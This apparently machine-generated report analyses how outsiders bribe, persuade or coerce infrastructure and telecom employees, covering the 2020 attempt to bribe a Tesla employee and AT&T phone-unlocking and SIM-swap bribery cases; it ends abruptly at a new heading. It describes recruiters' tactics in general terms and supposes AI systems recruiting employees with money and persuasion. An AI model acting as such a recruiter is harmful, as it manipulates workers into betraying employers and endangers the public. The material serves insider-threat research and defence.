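# Bribing, persuading and coercing infrastructure employees to help outside attackers

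## What recruiting an infrastructure insider means

Companies that supply power, water, telephone service, transport and industrial goods depend on staff and contractors who can open doors, log in to systems and run machinery. Outsiders who want to break into or damage such a company sometimes try to recruit one of these people by offering money, appealing to a grievance or a cause, or making threats. Criminals do this for profit, and intelligence services do it for information or sabotage. Security agencies treat such recruitment as one kind of insider threat, a term that also covers embezzlers, vengeful ex-employees and people who open malicious attachments by mistake.

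Security agencies expect recruiting insiders to become more attractive to attackers as other ways in close. *Insider Risk*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), argues in general terms that the better a company's physical and cyber defences, the more an attacker gains from someone already inside. *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, says an insider may be the most feasible way in even where remote defences work very well. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but neither agency supports it with a count of attempts.

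### Insiders, recruiters and operators

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance's *Categories of Insider Threats* points out that there is no standard vocabulary for the types of insider threat. In Britain, the meaning of "insider" has also changed. Until 2023 it meant a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Since May 2023, NPSA has used it for anyone who has, or used to have, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, whatever that person intends. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses nearly the same words, and its *Defining Insider Threats* gives contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff as examples.

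An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's sites, systems or knowledge, including contractors and people who left recently. This wider meaning is more useful for studying recruitment because recruiters choose among ordinary staff, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The older British definition excluded employees who turned down a bribe, but anyone who wants to know how many people say yes has to count them too.

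Contractors often get the same privileged access as regular employees, with different onboarding and uneven security training, according to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Malicious Insider Risk* (2025), an Australian government factsheet. Experts consulted for the US Department of Homeland Security's *National Risk Estimate* (2013) all agreed that companies underestimate this group.

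A recruiter is an outsider who asks an insider for help, and may be a criminal, a state service or an AI system. An approach is one request to one insider, whatever the answer. An operator is an employee who runs or maintains the physical process, for example from a control room. In official documents, however, the "owners and operators" of infrastructure are companies. Operators work through a control system, which is the computers and radio or network links that run pumps, breakers, valves and other equipment (engineers often call it SCADA).

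The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center names the electric grid, telecommunications networks, financial institutions, manufacturing plants, transport facilities and hospitals among them. This definition is broad enough to cover both a hospital receptionist and a grid dispatcher, so a statistic about "infrastructure insiders" may mostly describe people who could not switch anything off.

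### Five routes to an insider's help

Sometimes the insider volunteers, as when an engineer who feels cheated of a promotion offers designs to a competitor. Because nobody approached these insiders, their cases don't show how employees respond when somebody asks. Volunteers may still make up a fair part of the known cases. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, summarises roughly 1,100 malicious insiders in US cases. Of these, 238 colluded with at least one outsider, and outsiders had recruited or induced 157. If all 157 were among the 238, about a third of the colluders had an outside partner who, as far as the record shows, did not start the collusion.

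Bribery, the route most people think of, means offering money, or something worth money such as a job, in exchange for a specific act. In one well-documented case from the energy industry, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel enticed an employee of American Superconductor to steal the source code for the software his company made to control wind turbines. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), Sinovel promised him employment and $1.7 million, and he received $20,000. An insider's "price" can therefore mean the sum promised or the sum paid, which here differed by a factor of 85, and the promise is what has to persuade the insider.

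Recruiters can also persuade employees without money. A campaigner might convince a pipeline technician that the pipeline ought to stop, or a new friend might ask for a favour. Persuasion can be hard to separate from deception. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre distinguishes insiders who serve an outsider willingly, under coercion or unknowingly. An employee who thinks he is helping the IT department belongs in the last group. He hasn't agreed to help an outsider, so his case is little evidence of willingness. An employee who knows he is breaking the rules but is wrong about whom he is helping is harder to classify. I would count him as persuaded, since he chose to break his employer's rules.

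A recruiter coerces an employee by threatening harm if they refuse, such as publishing a secret or hurting a family member. A high rate of compliance under threat would reflect fear, so it would not predict how many employees would accept an offer of money.

Finally, an attacker can plant someone who takes the job in order to do harm. Vetting before hiring is the obvious barrier. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a magazine article on the work of the security scholar Paul Martin, cites a 2013 British government study in which deliberate infiltration accounted for 6% of insider incidents. The figure fits the common view that most harmful insiders turn after they join. It is probably too low, though, because a competent infiltrator prepares from the start to avoid detection and is less likely to be counted.

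Official lists classify insiders differently. Theis (2020), in *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, sorts insiders who spy into volunteers, people recruited in place and people dispatched. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), from NPSA's predecessor, puts coercion and recruitment by a third party under one heading. It also includes two types of insider who need no recruiter: employees who act alone for personal benefit and those who do harm by accident. CPNI adds that people commonly have more than one motive, with financial gain the most common primary one and disgruntlement a significant factor. The recruitment routes therefore overlap in practice. A bribe may succeed because the employee was already angry, in which case a record that gives only "money" as the motive is incomplete.

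### Why access differs in value

Some clerks in phone company shops can move a customer's number to a new SIM card. This is routine work because customers often lose their phones. If the new card belongs to a thief, the thief starts to receive the victim's login codes, a fraud that investigators call a SIM swap. Each swap harms one customer, and a recruiter who is refused in one shop can try another.

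An office worker at a water company can give a recruiter a foothold in the office network by running a file. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* describes cases from several infrastructure sectors in which employees used USB sticks to install malware on their employer's systems, and the malware then communicated with an outside attacker. Whether the foothold leads to the pumps depends on how the company has connected the office network to its control system, and someone with the right skills still has to get from one to the other.

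An operator's job is to send commands to the equipment, so a recruited operator can stop a pump without malware or a route through the office network. A former contractor did something close to this at Maroochy in Australia, though no recruiter was involved. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre lists control operators among the roles with privileged access, and warns that physical control systems are sometimes poorly protected against insiders because companies focus on digital networks. But there are far fewer operators than shop clerks, each controls only part of the system, and a stopped pump may quickly trigger an alarm or draw colleagues' attention.

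An operator may also be less willing to help than a phone-shop clerk, who can tell himself that the bank will refund the customer. The operator knows what happens to the town when the water stops, and may well live there. The share of clerks who take bribes therefore may not predict how many control-room staff would. Known cases of collusion also tend to occur outside control rooms. In the incidents that CISA describes as frequent, cybercriminals recruit insiders for fraud, theft of intellectual property or espionage, but not for physical disruption.

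### From approach to act, and what the evidence covers

Recruitment has five stages. The recruiter approaches an insider, the insider answers, agrees, acts, and stays undetected. The acceptance rate is the share of approached insiders who agree and act, so it is the product of three smaller rates:

acceptance rate = (share who answer) × (share of those who agree) × (share of those who act)

In a hypothetical case where 30% of approached insiders answer, 10% of those agree and half of those who agree go through with it, the acceptance rate is 1.5%. A study that counted everyone who agreed would report 3%. The reporting rate is the share of approached insiders who tell their employer or the authorities. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because many people presumably ignore the message and tell nobody. Others might agree, lose their nerve and then report the approach.

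What "undetected" means also depends on what the recruiter wants. A thief who needs months of access needs an insider who stays hidden that long. A single act of sabotage only requires that nobody intervenes beforehand, and a recruiter who does not care what happens to the insider afterwards can ignore the last stage almost entirely.

No single kind of evidence covers all five stages. Court records are the most detailed, with names, sums and messages, but they cover only people who were caught and whom prosecutors chose to charge. The Software Engineering Institute says its figures leave out cases that were dismissed or settled, and that most of the rest come from federal criminal courts. In that collection, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders, or 14.0%. Because this is a share of known offenders, and the number of employees approached is unknown, it can't be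 used to calculate the acceptance rate, which is the share of approached employees who offend.

Many cases also never reach a court. The National Insider Threat Task Force's guide cites analysts who estimate that close to 75% of insider thefts go unreported or undetected. The guide does not explain how they arrived at that number, and it covers only theft, so I would conclude only that a large share of cases stays hidden. Failed approaches are sometimes recorded, usually because the employee reported them, as in the 2020 attempt to bribe a Tesla employee in Nevada. Refusals that employees keep to themselves are almost never recorded, though they may be the most common outcome. Sabotage itself comes to light because a burst main or a dark substation is hard to hide, but the person who asked for it may remain unknown.

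Advertisements come at the start of the recruitment process. When a ransomware group (criminals who lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment) posts an offer to employees, the post shows that the group wants insiders and what price it is willing to name. But posting costs almost nothing, and the offer doesn't show whether anyone answered or whether the group would have paid.

Surveys usually question managers or security staff, who know only about the approaches that employees reported and the incidents that the company noticed, and may not remember them all. In a 2013 survey that the National Insider Threat Task Force quotes, over a third of 355 IT professionals said they had experienced insider attacks. Spectorsoft, which ran the survey, was a computer-monitoring company that stood to gain from a high figure. Surveys like these can undercount because managers don't hear about approaches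 that employees keep to themselves, but they can also overcount because people who have experienced an incident may be more willing to answer questions about incidents.

Only experiments give a reliable count of how many people were approached, because the researchers send the approaches themselves. In the study behind *Economic Espionage*, psychologists at MITRE, an American research organisation, sent 300 randomly chosen employees of one company a series of LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. Each message was more explicit than the last. Such an experiment can measure who answers and who reports the messages, but it cannot measure the later stages of recruitment because researchers cannot ethically continue until someone commits a crime. Not reporting a message does not mean that an employee agreed to anything.

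Vetting rules and tests of AI systems are less direct evidence of the acceptance rate. The rules show which jobs a government worries about and what obstacles a recruiter faces. The tests can show how well a system persuades people, but generally when those people risk much less than losing a career and going to prison.

Governments have known about these gaps for a long time. When the Department of Homeland Security assessed the insider risk to all 16 sectors in 2013, it relied on expert judgement and tabletop exercises, and it named the lack of detailed, reliable data on insider attacks as one of two main obstacles. It added that the available data did little to explain why the United States had not seen a significant increase in such attacks. A low acceptance rate would explain this, as would a small number of approaches or a large number of attacks that nobody recognised as an insider's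 work. These possibilities have very different implications for a recruiter who can suddenly make many more approaches.

An AI system might be such a recruiter, writing to employees, answering their doubts and offering them money or favours. How many employees would agree and act, how many would report the approach, and would either share be different with a human recruiter? CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide covers outsiders who use AI to deceive employees, for example with deepfakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). But an employee who knowingly takes an AI's money need not have been deceived.

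## The 2020 attempt to bribe a Tesla employee in Nevada

In the summer of 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, offered an employee of Tesla's battery factory near Reno, Nevada, $500,000 to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI then listened in on the negotiation. Few other cases show in such detail how a recruiter makes his first approach, what he offers and how he responds when the employee asks for more.

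Most of the story comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn statement by FBI agent Michael Hughes. Nobody recorded the first offer, so Hughes relied on the employee's account of it, although WhatsApp messages and travel records support what the employee said about the days around it. The FBI recorded or monitored five later meetings. The men spoke Russian, and Hughes worked from summary translations that he describes as subject to revision. Kriuchkov eventually pleaded guilty, so only some details remain in doubt.

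Hughes refers to the target only as "Victim Company A". Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed on Twitter that his company was the target. Pressman describes the employee as a Russian immigrant with no criminal record.

### From a WhatsApp message to an offer

On 16 July Kriuchkov sent the employee a WhatsApp message saying that he was travelling to the United States and would like to visit. The two had known each other in 2016, and a mutual acquaintance had given Kriuchkov the employee's number. The employee invited Kriuchkov, provided he came before 7 August.

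Kriuchkov entered the country on a tourist visa on 28 July and reached Nevada three days later. He spent the weekend sightseeing with the employee and two of the employee's associates, at Emerald Pools in California and then at Lake Tahoe. He paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at his hotel. He tried to avoid being photographed. When the group wanted a picture at sunset, he said he would just remember the view, but he reluctantly gave in.

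Hughes writes that criminals and spies often spend lavishly on people they hope to recruit. Kriuchkov may have wanted the employee to feel indebted to him, and the employee seems to have felt that way. When the two went out alone on 3 August, the employee insisted on buying dinner because Kriuchkov had covered the other expenses.

They moved on to a bar and drank heavily until last call. Kriuchkov said there that he had really come to America to see the employee. He said he worked for a "group" that paid employees to introduce malware into their companies' networks, and that it would pay the employee $500,000 in cash or Bitcoin. When the employee hesitated, he offered to add something from his own fee. He told the employee to think about it for a few days and not to tell anyone.

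The group planned to steal Tesla's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. They would flood Tesla's network with junk traffic to keep the security staff busy while the malware copied files out. Some later accounts make the plan sound more destructive. *Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla* (Ritter, Bajak and Sonner) describes a scheme to "cripple" the plant with ransomware, and the Tesla investigator who handled the case remembers talk of encrypting data as well. The complaint mentions neither. The charge was conspiracy to intentionally cause damage to a protected computer, but nobody alleged a plan to harm batteries, machinery or people.

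The employee was asked only to plug in a thumb drive or open an email attachment, and later to supply information about the network. A saboteur would ask an operator for something very different, so the employee's answer is evidence about helping thieves steal from an employer rather than about sabotage.

### The report, and where the $1 million came from

The employee told his manager, who told the site's security officer, who called Charles Finfrock. Finfrock gives this account in *Human Intelligence Recruitment of an Employee to Deliver Ransomware*, a podcast by the security firm Nisos. The podcast does not name the company, but Nisos elsewhere identifies Finfrock as Tesla's insider threat program manager. Finfrock first checked that the employee did not constantly report strange things, and then interviewed him. All of this happened within hours. Finfrock says it would have been easy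 to dismiss the story, since security teams did not often hear of someone being offered half a million dollars to plant malware.

According to Pressman, the employee called the FBI himself. According to the complaint and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, the employee told the company, which told the FBI. The difference matters for anyone counting such approaches, because a company that hears of one first can decide not to tell anyone else.

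By 7 August, four days after the offer, FBI agents were watching and recording. Kriuchkov texted at about three that morning to ask for a meeting. The employee made excuses, and Kriuchkov replied that he had not driven for 12 hours to be turned away. They met that afternoon in his rental car at a gas station parking lot. According to the U.S. Department of Justice complaint, the employee said that the request had caused him a lot of stress and that he would need more money to agree. When Kriuchkov asked how much, the employee said $1 million.

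Kriuchkov was sympathetic to the employee's request for $1 million but had to ask the group, and on 18 August he reported that it had agreed. The figure in most headlines therefore came from the employee, who proposed it while the FBI was recording Kriuchkov. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) states that Kriuchkov promised the employee $1 million, which is accurate but leaves out who named the figure. At sentencing, the judge put the offer at $500,000.

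Neither sum is good evidence of what this employee would have accepted. He did not take the $500,000, and he had already reported the approach when he asked for $1 million. Finfrock says the FBI directed his requests for assurances and advance payment, and it may have directed the demand for $1 million too. The figure is better evidence about the group, which doubled its promise within 11 days of his request. Its opening offer was therefore well below the most it would promise.

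Part of the increase apparently came out of Kriuchkov's own fee. On 7 August he said the group was paying him $500,000 for recruiting the employee, and that he would give up $300,000 to $450,000 of it. Later in the conversation he said $50,000 to $100,000 would be enough for him. He said that when the group accepted the higher figure, it cut his share to $250,000. If that is true, his fee covered half of the employee's extra $500,000.

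### Who goes first

Neither party to a bribe can sue if the other breaks the deal, so whoever acts first, the employee by installing the malware or the group by paying, risks getting nothing in return. Kriuchkov and the employee discussed this risk on 7 August. The employee asked for $50,000 in advance so that he would not risk doing the job unpaid. Kriuchkov called this reasonable but said he had only $10,000 with him because of customs restrictions. He then asked what would stop the employee from taking the advance and disappearing. The employee answered that the group would surely find some leverage over him.

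That was a realistic answer. An employee who has taken criminals' money can lose his job and his freedom if they expose him, and he cannot easily ask for help. The threat of exposure protects the recruiter's advance payment, but it also means that an employee who could have refused the bribe may be coerced once he has accepted it.

On 17 August Kriuchkov said the group had never paid anyone in advance and was not comfortable starting now. He telephoned another member, whom agents believed to be overseas, and the two of them suggested something like an escrow account, in which a third party that both sides trust holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller has done the work. The group proposed the website as the third party, and the man on the phone said he would explain how to withdraw the money afterwards. The employee said he could not trust anyone and asked whether the group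 could send $50,000 to Kriuchkov, who would turn it into cash. The man agreed, but only if Kriuchkov held the money until the job was done, which would in effect have made an old acquaintance of the employee the escrow agent.

Even that lasted only a day. On 18 August Kriuchkov said that he had talked to the group all night and that it refused to pay in advance. He offered instead to promise the $1 million in a video recorded with the employee, which he presented as a contract. The video would not have made anyone pay. It might have given the employee evidence against Kriuchkov, but the group could also have used it against the employee.

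The next evening the group gave way and agreed to send an advance in Bitcoin worth $8,500 to $11,000, depending on the exchange rate. Kriuchkov said this was because the employee had not been happy. The FBI set up the Bitcoin wallet so that it would have access. On 21 August, however, Kriuchkov said that no money was coming yet. He said the group was finishing another project with a large payout, and told the employee to do nothing until the transfer arrived, perhaps in a few days. Finfrock says that, to the best of his knowledge, no money changed hands.

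The group agreed to pay $1 million afterwards but refused to pay 5% of that beforehand, agreeing instead to an advance of about 1%. One explanation is that it didn't intend to pay the $1 million. Another is that it had learned to be careful, because paying in advance attracts people who take the money and vanish. Kriuchkov mentioned an earlier project that had failed because of the recruited employee, and he also said that finding the money was not the problem. The complaint doesn't show which explanation is right, and the employee had no way to find out.

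Any advertised bribe, including the public offers that ransomware groups make to employees, is worth less to an employee who doubts he will be paid. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that a group will pay him $1 million, the promise is worth $100,000 to him on average, before he subtracts anything for the risk of prison. Raising the chance of payment to 20% would add as much value as doubling the offer to $2 million. A large offer from a stranger may therefore be much less tempting than it looks.

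### What the group claimed about its business

The employee told agents that, according to Kriuchkov, the group expected $4 million from Tesla, of which its boss would get $2 million. Kriuchkov also said the group had to pay $250,000 for malware written specifically for Tesla's network, which would take 10 to 12 days to prepare once the employee had agreed. With $1 million for the employee and $250,000 for Kriuchkov, these sums come to $3.5 million, which leaves $500,000 for everyone else. The employee's share would be a quarter of the ransom, and Kriuchkov said the group had never paid a recruit so much.

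He also said that victims usually bargain. One company had paid $4 million after a demand for $6 million, and only one had paid in full. It is unclear whether the $4 million sought from Tesla was an opening demand or the amount the group hoped to receive. If Tesla had also bargained the price down by a third, the group would have received about $2.7 million and owed $1.5 million of it to the employee, Kriuchkov and the malware's author. The remaining $1.2 million would not have covered the boss's $2 million share, and a group with margins like these has a good reason to pay its recruits last.

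Kriuchkov said that an employee had installed malware for the group at every company he listed. He said the oldest project was three and a half years old and the insider still worked at the company. He also claimed to have taken part in two projects himself. Nobody has publicly confirmed any of this. ClearanceJobs' *Tesla insider works with FBI to turn the tables* (2020) notes that the travel company CWT paid a $4.5 million ransom on 27 July, the day before Kriuchkov arrived, and compares this with the $6 million demand he described. Only the amounts are similar, and nothing in the comparison suggests that an insider helped the attackers at CWT.

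Kriuchkov had a reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to calm a man who was afraid of being caught. Finfrock believed the employee but was less sure about Kriuchkov, and says this might have been the group's first such attempt or its twentieth. Before the telephone call on 17 August, Kriuchkov asked the employee not to mention that he had talked about other victims. He could have asked this because he had revealed real secrets, or because he had made them up and did not want his colleague to hear.

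### The arrest and the sentence

The FBI contacted Kriuchkov after the last meeting. He drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket, and agents arrested him there on 22 August. He first pleaded not guilty, but in March 2021 he pleaded guilty to the single conspiracy count, which carried up to five years in prison. The plea agreement, which Cimpanu (2021) obtained for *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty*, set a sentencing range of four to ten months, with no fine and $14,824.88 in restitution to Tesla.

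The judge sentenced Kriuchkov to ten months, nearly all of which he had already served. The Butler Eagle's *Failed Tesla hack ends in Russian's expulsion* (2021) dates the sentencing to 24 May 2021. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*, the restitution covered the time the company spent investigating the case and handing it to the FBI, and Kriuchkov was to stay in custody until he left the country. Finfrock confirms that he was deported.

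Finfrock attributes the light sentence partly to how early Tesla stopped the plot. The employee reported it so soon that the company lost little besides its investigators' time, and prosecutors could show the court only a small loss. He calls this a loophole because recruiters who are stopped sooner can expect lighter sentences.

### How much one failed approach can show

The best-documented part of the case is that an employee was offered $500,000 by someone he knew and reported it within days. His reasons are harder to establish. Hughes writes that the employee cooperated out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, and that he neither asked for nor was offered payment or help with immigration. This may well be true, but Hughes was vouching for his source in an application for an arrest warrant. Finfrock credits training, because Tesla had told its staff that something like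 this might happen and what to do about it. He helped run that programme, so he has some reason to think well of it. He also says the company was lucky that the employee didn't take the money.

These explanations are compatible. The employee may have wanted to tell someone out of loyalty and known whom to tell because of his training. Fear may also have contributed, since he was being asked to trust his future to people he had never met. We can't tell from one case how much each cause mattered, or how often employees report bribery attempts.

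The case is more informative about the effort and risk of recruiting in person. Kriuchkov spent 25 days in the United States, rented two cars and drove back and forth between California and Nevada to recruit one employee, who did not have a technical job. The trip also put him within the FBI's reach. Ritter and colleagues quote Charles Carmakal of the security firm FireEye, who said the attackers could have tried this from thousands of miles away without putting anyone at risk. Brett Callow, an analyst at the antivirus company Emsisoft, told them that taking such a risk might point to an intelligence operation, or simply to criminals who thought it worthwhile. Prosecutors never alleged a link to the Russian government. When Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, they had not charged any of the men he had spoken to by telephone.

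Coming in person had advantages. Kriuchkov could revive an old friendship over a weekend, and he could see the employee hesitate and raise the offer on the spot. A person or AI system recruiting only by message would avoid the risk of arrest in Reno but would have to win the employee's trust as a stranger. Still, the visit helped Kriuchkov less than he thought. After four days the employee was an FBI informant, and Kriuchkov apparently did not notice in two more weeks of meetings. He must have taken the employee's worries about money as a sign that the man was about to agree.

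If the employee had accepted, the public would probably never have heard of him. The group planned to disguise the theft as an outside attack, and opening an infected email attachment would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Kriuchkov claimed that the group could also make another employee look responsible. Tesla might have paid quietly, and its investigators might have recorded the cause as a careless click. Finfrock therefore advises companies to take a second look at employees who open malicious links. He also says he would be surprised if insiders were not helping in the vast majority of ransomware cases, but he bases this only on his professional experience. The Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) reports Callow's view that most attackers break in over the internet.

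We can't tell from court records which of them is right. Suppose recruiters make 100 approaches like this one. Twenty employees report it, 75 refuse and keep quiet, and five accept and are never found out. If a quarter of the reports lead to a public case, the record will contain five failures and no successes. The record would be the same if those five had also refused and kept quiet, although the acceptance rate would be zero instead of 5%.

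## Telecom and payment-company employees who took bribes

The Tesla employee reported a man he knew who had offered him half a million dollars. Phone company employees have accepted far smaller bribes, in one case from a stranger on Facebook, and some kept working for their recruiters for years. Their cases show that bribing infrastructure staff can work, although these employees mostly sold routine access to phones and customer accounts.

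### What an employee's login can do

A SIM swap moves the victim's phone number to the thief's SIM card, so the thief receives the victim's login codes. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often text codes for password resets as well, so a thief who knows some of the victim's personal details can reset the password and empty the account. Kimionte Bennett of Texas and his partners caused losses of about $1.77 million with SIM swaps, according to the Department of Justice's *Waxahachie Man Sentenced to 70 Months in Federal Prison*. Prosecutors did not mention a bribed employee in his case. Thieves can also get a swap by calling customer service and pretending to be the customer.

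Unlocking a phone is a different fraud, and the phone company is the main victim. American carriers used to sell expensive phones at a discount or on instalments, and locked each phone to their own network until the customer had paid. An employee with the right login could unlock a phone by entering its identifying number, called an IMEI, even if the customer hadn't finished paying. The owner could then move to a cheaper carrier and stop paying, or sell the phone for use elsewhere.

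In either fraud, the carrier's computers make the change because an authorised employee requested it. The employee needs no technical skill, and a single fraudulent request looks much like a legitimate one. The company is more likely to notice an unusual number of requests, or a complaint from a customer whose phone has lost service.

### Five years in an AT&T call centre

In June or July 2012, Muhammad Fahd, from Karachi, used the name Frank Zhang to contact an employee of AT&T's call centre in Bothell, Washington, on Facebook. He offered the employee significant sums to secretly unlock phones. He also asked the employee to recruit colleagues, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. Prosecutors alleged in an indictment that Fahd paid some of his early recruits to find other employees who would take bribes, according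 to the Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019).

At first Fahd sent the employees batches of IMEI numbers and they unlocked the phones themselves. He sold the service to the public through a website. In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder, and around then some of his recruits left or lost their jobs. Fahd then hired a programmer to write malware for AT&T's computers. Employees gave Fahd confidential information about the system and installed a first program that collected more, including their colleagues' login details. A later version let Fahd unlock phones from Pakistan.

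It is unclear how many of the people who installed the malware had already been unlocking phones for Fahd. The Department of Justice says the remaining recruits helped install it, while The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* (2021) reports that Fahd bribed another employee to do so. Someone who had taken his money for months might have seen the malware as one more favour, and had reason to fear exposure if he refused. A new recruit would have agreed to plant malware from the start, which is closer to what the Tesla employee refused to do.

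AT&T's engineers noticed that unusually many unlocks came from Bothell. After an internal investigation in 2015, the company fired and sued several employees, but the scheme continued until 2017. AT&T calculated that Fahd and his recruits unlocked 1,900,033 phones, which cost it about $201.5 million. The dollar figure covers only phones that customers had not finished paying for and leaves out lost service contracts, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme* (2021). Police in Hong Kong arrested Fahd in 2018, and a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 12 years in prison in September 2021. Marc Sapatin, his main contact at AT&T, got 18 months, and two other employees got probation.

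News reports give two totals for the bribes. FOX 13 Seattle says Fahd paid three workers $922,000, and Top Class Actions (2021) puts it more exactly at $921,700. Reports from 2019, including ABC7's *AT&T employees bribed more than $1M over five years to unlock phones* and Schneier's *AT&T Employees Took Bribes to Unlock Smartphones*, put the total above $1 million. That figure comes from the indictment and covers everything AT&T insiders received from Fahd and a partner, who has since died. Both totals can be right if the other $80,000 or so went to other employees or came from the partner. Prosecutors gave no breakdown when they announced the charges or the sentence.

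One employee received $428,500 over five years, or about $86,000 a year, which is probably more than the call centre paid. The bribes were cheap for Fahd, totalling $921,700, or about 49 cents per phone, while AT&T lost about $106 on each phone. Prosecutors could trace at least $5.3 million that Fahd made, so the bribes came to at most about a sixth of what he made. Kriuchkov's group had promised the Tesla employee a quarter of the expected ransom.

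Fahd could also avoid the problem of who goes first, which Kriuchkov and the Tesla employee argued over for two weeks, because he could pay for unlocked phones one batch at a time. An employee who unlocked a batch and was not paid would have lost little and could stop. Fahd risked only the price of one batch, and each completed payment gave both sides a reason to trust each other on the next. Still, he and his partner allegedly delivered some of the bribes in person rather than remotely. The acting US attorney also accused him of intimidation, though FOX 13 Seattle gives no details.

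Using employees to recruit their colleagues probably raised his acceptance rate. A coworker may know who is short of money and who would report the offer to a manager, while a stranger on Facebook has to guess who might agree. The first employee's acceptance shows that a cold approach can succeed, but the later recruits heard the offer from someone they knew. When they announced the case, prosecutors did not say how many employees refused either approach.

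### What shop staff earned for SIM swaps

Kenneth Carter worked in an AT&T shop in Portland, Oregon, from May 2018 to November 2019. A partner picked out victims who had online bank accounts and sent Carter their phone numbers and personal details. Carter moved the numbers to phones the group controlled, then helped pass on the login codes that arrived. Townhall's *Fired AT&T Employee's Fraud Scheme Ends in Federal Prison* (2026), which follows the prosecutors' account, says that he and the other conspirators typically received $1,000 to $2,000 per swap. It is unclear whether Carter kept all of that or shared it.

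The group tried to steal at least $593,963 from three victims, or nearly $200,000 each, so even a payment of $2,000 per swap would have been about 1% of that amount. Daily Tidings' *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (2026) wrongly treats the whole sum as stolen, although banks stopped some of the transfers. The judge ordered Carter to repay $99,528, the amount one victim had lost. Carter also admitted swapping other customers' numbers, so his total earnings are unknown.

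Agents searched his home in November 2019 and AT&T dismissed him, but he did not plead guilty until March 2026 and received his 16-month sentence that September. For more than six years, a former colleague who knew about the search would have seen that he had lost his job but had not gone to prison. If employees judge the risk of taking a bribe by what happens to people they know, delays like this make the risk look smaller than it is.

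Sentences in similar cases vary widely. In Orlando, Coury Badnell, a manager at an office of a major wireless company, used his access to get around its security checks so that he and three younger men could steal more than $509,475 in cryptocurrency. He received 27 months, the longest of the four sentences, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Men Sentenced To Federal Prison For Sim-Swapping Scheme Based In Orlando* (2023). Zena Dounson, who worked in an AT&T shop in a San Antonio mall, got two months in prison and five years of probation. KSAT's *San Antonio man, woman sentenced in SIM card swapping fraud scheme* (2023) reports that she gave an accomplice access to customers' accounts by adding him as an authorised user. The accomplice got 33 months, and the court ordered both to pay $282,000 in restitution.

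Neither account gives the employee's pay or makes clear who proposed the scheme. Badnell and Dounson may have accepted offers or proposed the schemes themselves, so their cases may not be examples of outsiders successfully recruiting employees. There is better evidence of outside recruitment by a gang that called itself The Community, whose members stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. They bribed telecom employees and impersonated customers on the phone, according to The Record's *Member of group connected to multimillion-dollar cryptocurrency theft sentenced*.

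In April 2024, employees of T-Mobile and Verizon received text messages offering them $300 for each SIM swap. Criminals also advertise publicly for telecom staff, but these messages went directly to individual employees. The texts became public, so at least some recipients told someone about them. It is not known how many employees received the offer or how many accepted it.

The offer was also well below the $1,000 to $2,000 in Carter's case. The sender may have meant it as an opening bid, or he may have thought someone would accept $300 if he wrote to enough people.

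US regulators have since required carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number, and to notify them when someone requests a SIM change. The first rule should work better against impostors than against an employee who can record a check that never took place. The notice is harder for one employee to get around, provided the system sends it automatically and the customer reads it before the thief gets into their bank account.

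### Attackers who did not need to pay

Argishti Khudaverdyan ran an unlocking business much like Fahd's, but he mostly stole the logins he used. He sent T-Mobile employees fake company emails to get their passwords, and he tricked the company's IT help desk. He and others took the credentials of more than 50 employees across the United States and unlocked hundreds of thousands of phones, according to the IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022). The scheme ran from 2014 to 2019 and brought him more than $25 million, nearly five times what prosecutors could trace to Fahd.

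Khudaverdyan deceived these employees, so their case isn't evidence that employees are willing to take bribes. But deception limits the price of a bribe, because a criminal who can get the same login with a convincing email has little reason to pay much for it, or to risk an approach that the employee might report. Bribery makes more sense when the attacker needs an insider to do more than type a password.

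Khudaverdyan had some inside knowledge himself, having co-owned a T-Mobile shop for part of 2017. T-Mobile ended his contract that June, partly because of his suspicious computer activity, but he continued the scheme for two more years. Around 2013, while managing a business customer's account at a telecom company, Richard Sherman set up fake affiliate accounts that had permission to unlock phones in bulk. He later left the company, but he and his partners used the accounts until someone discovered the fraud in August 2020. Other people paid Sherman for the unlocks, but the Department of Justice's *Former Employee of Telecommunications Company Admits to Wire Fraud Conspiracy* does not say that any of them recruited him, so he looks more like an insider who found his own customers.

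### A login to Brazil's payment system

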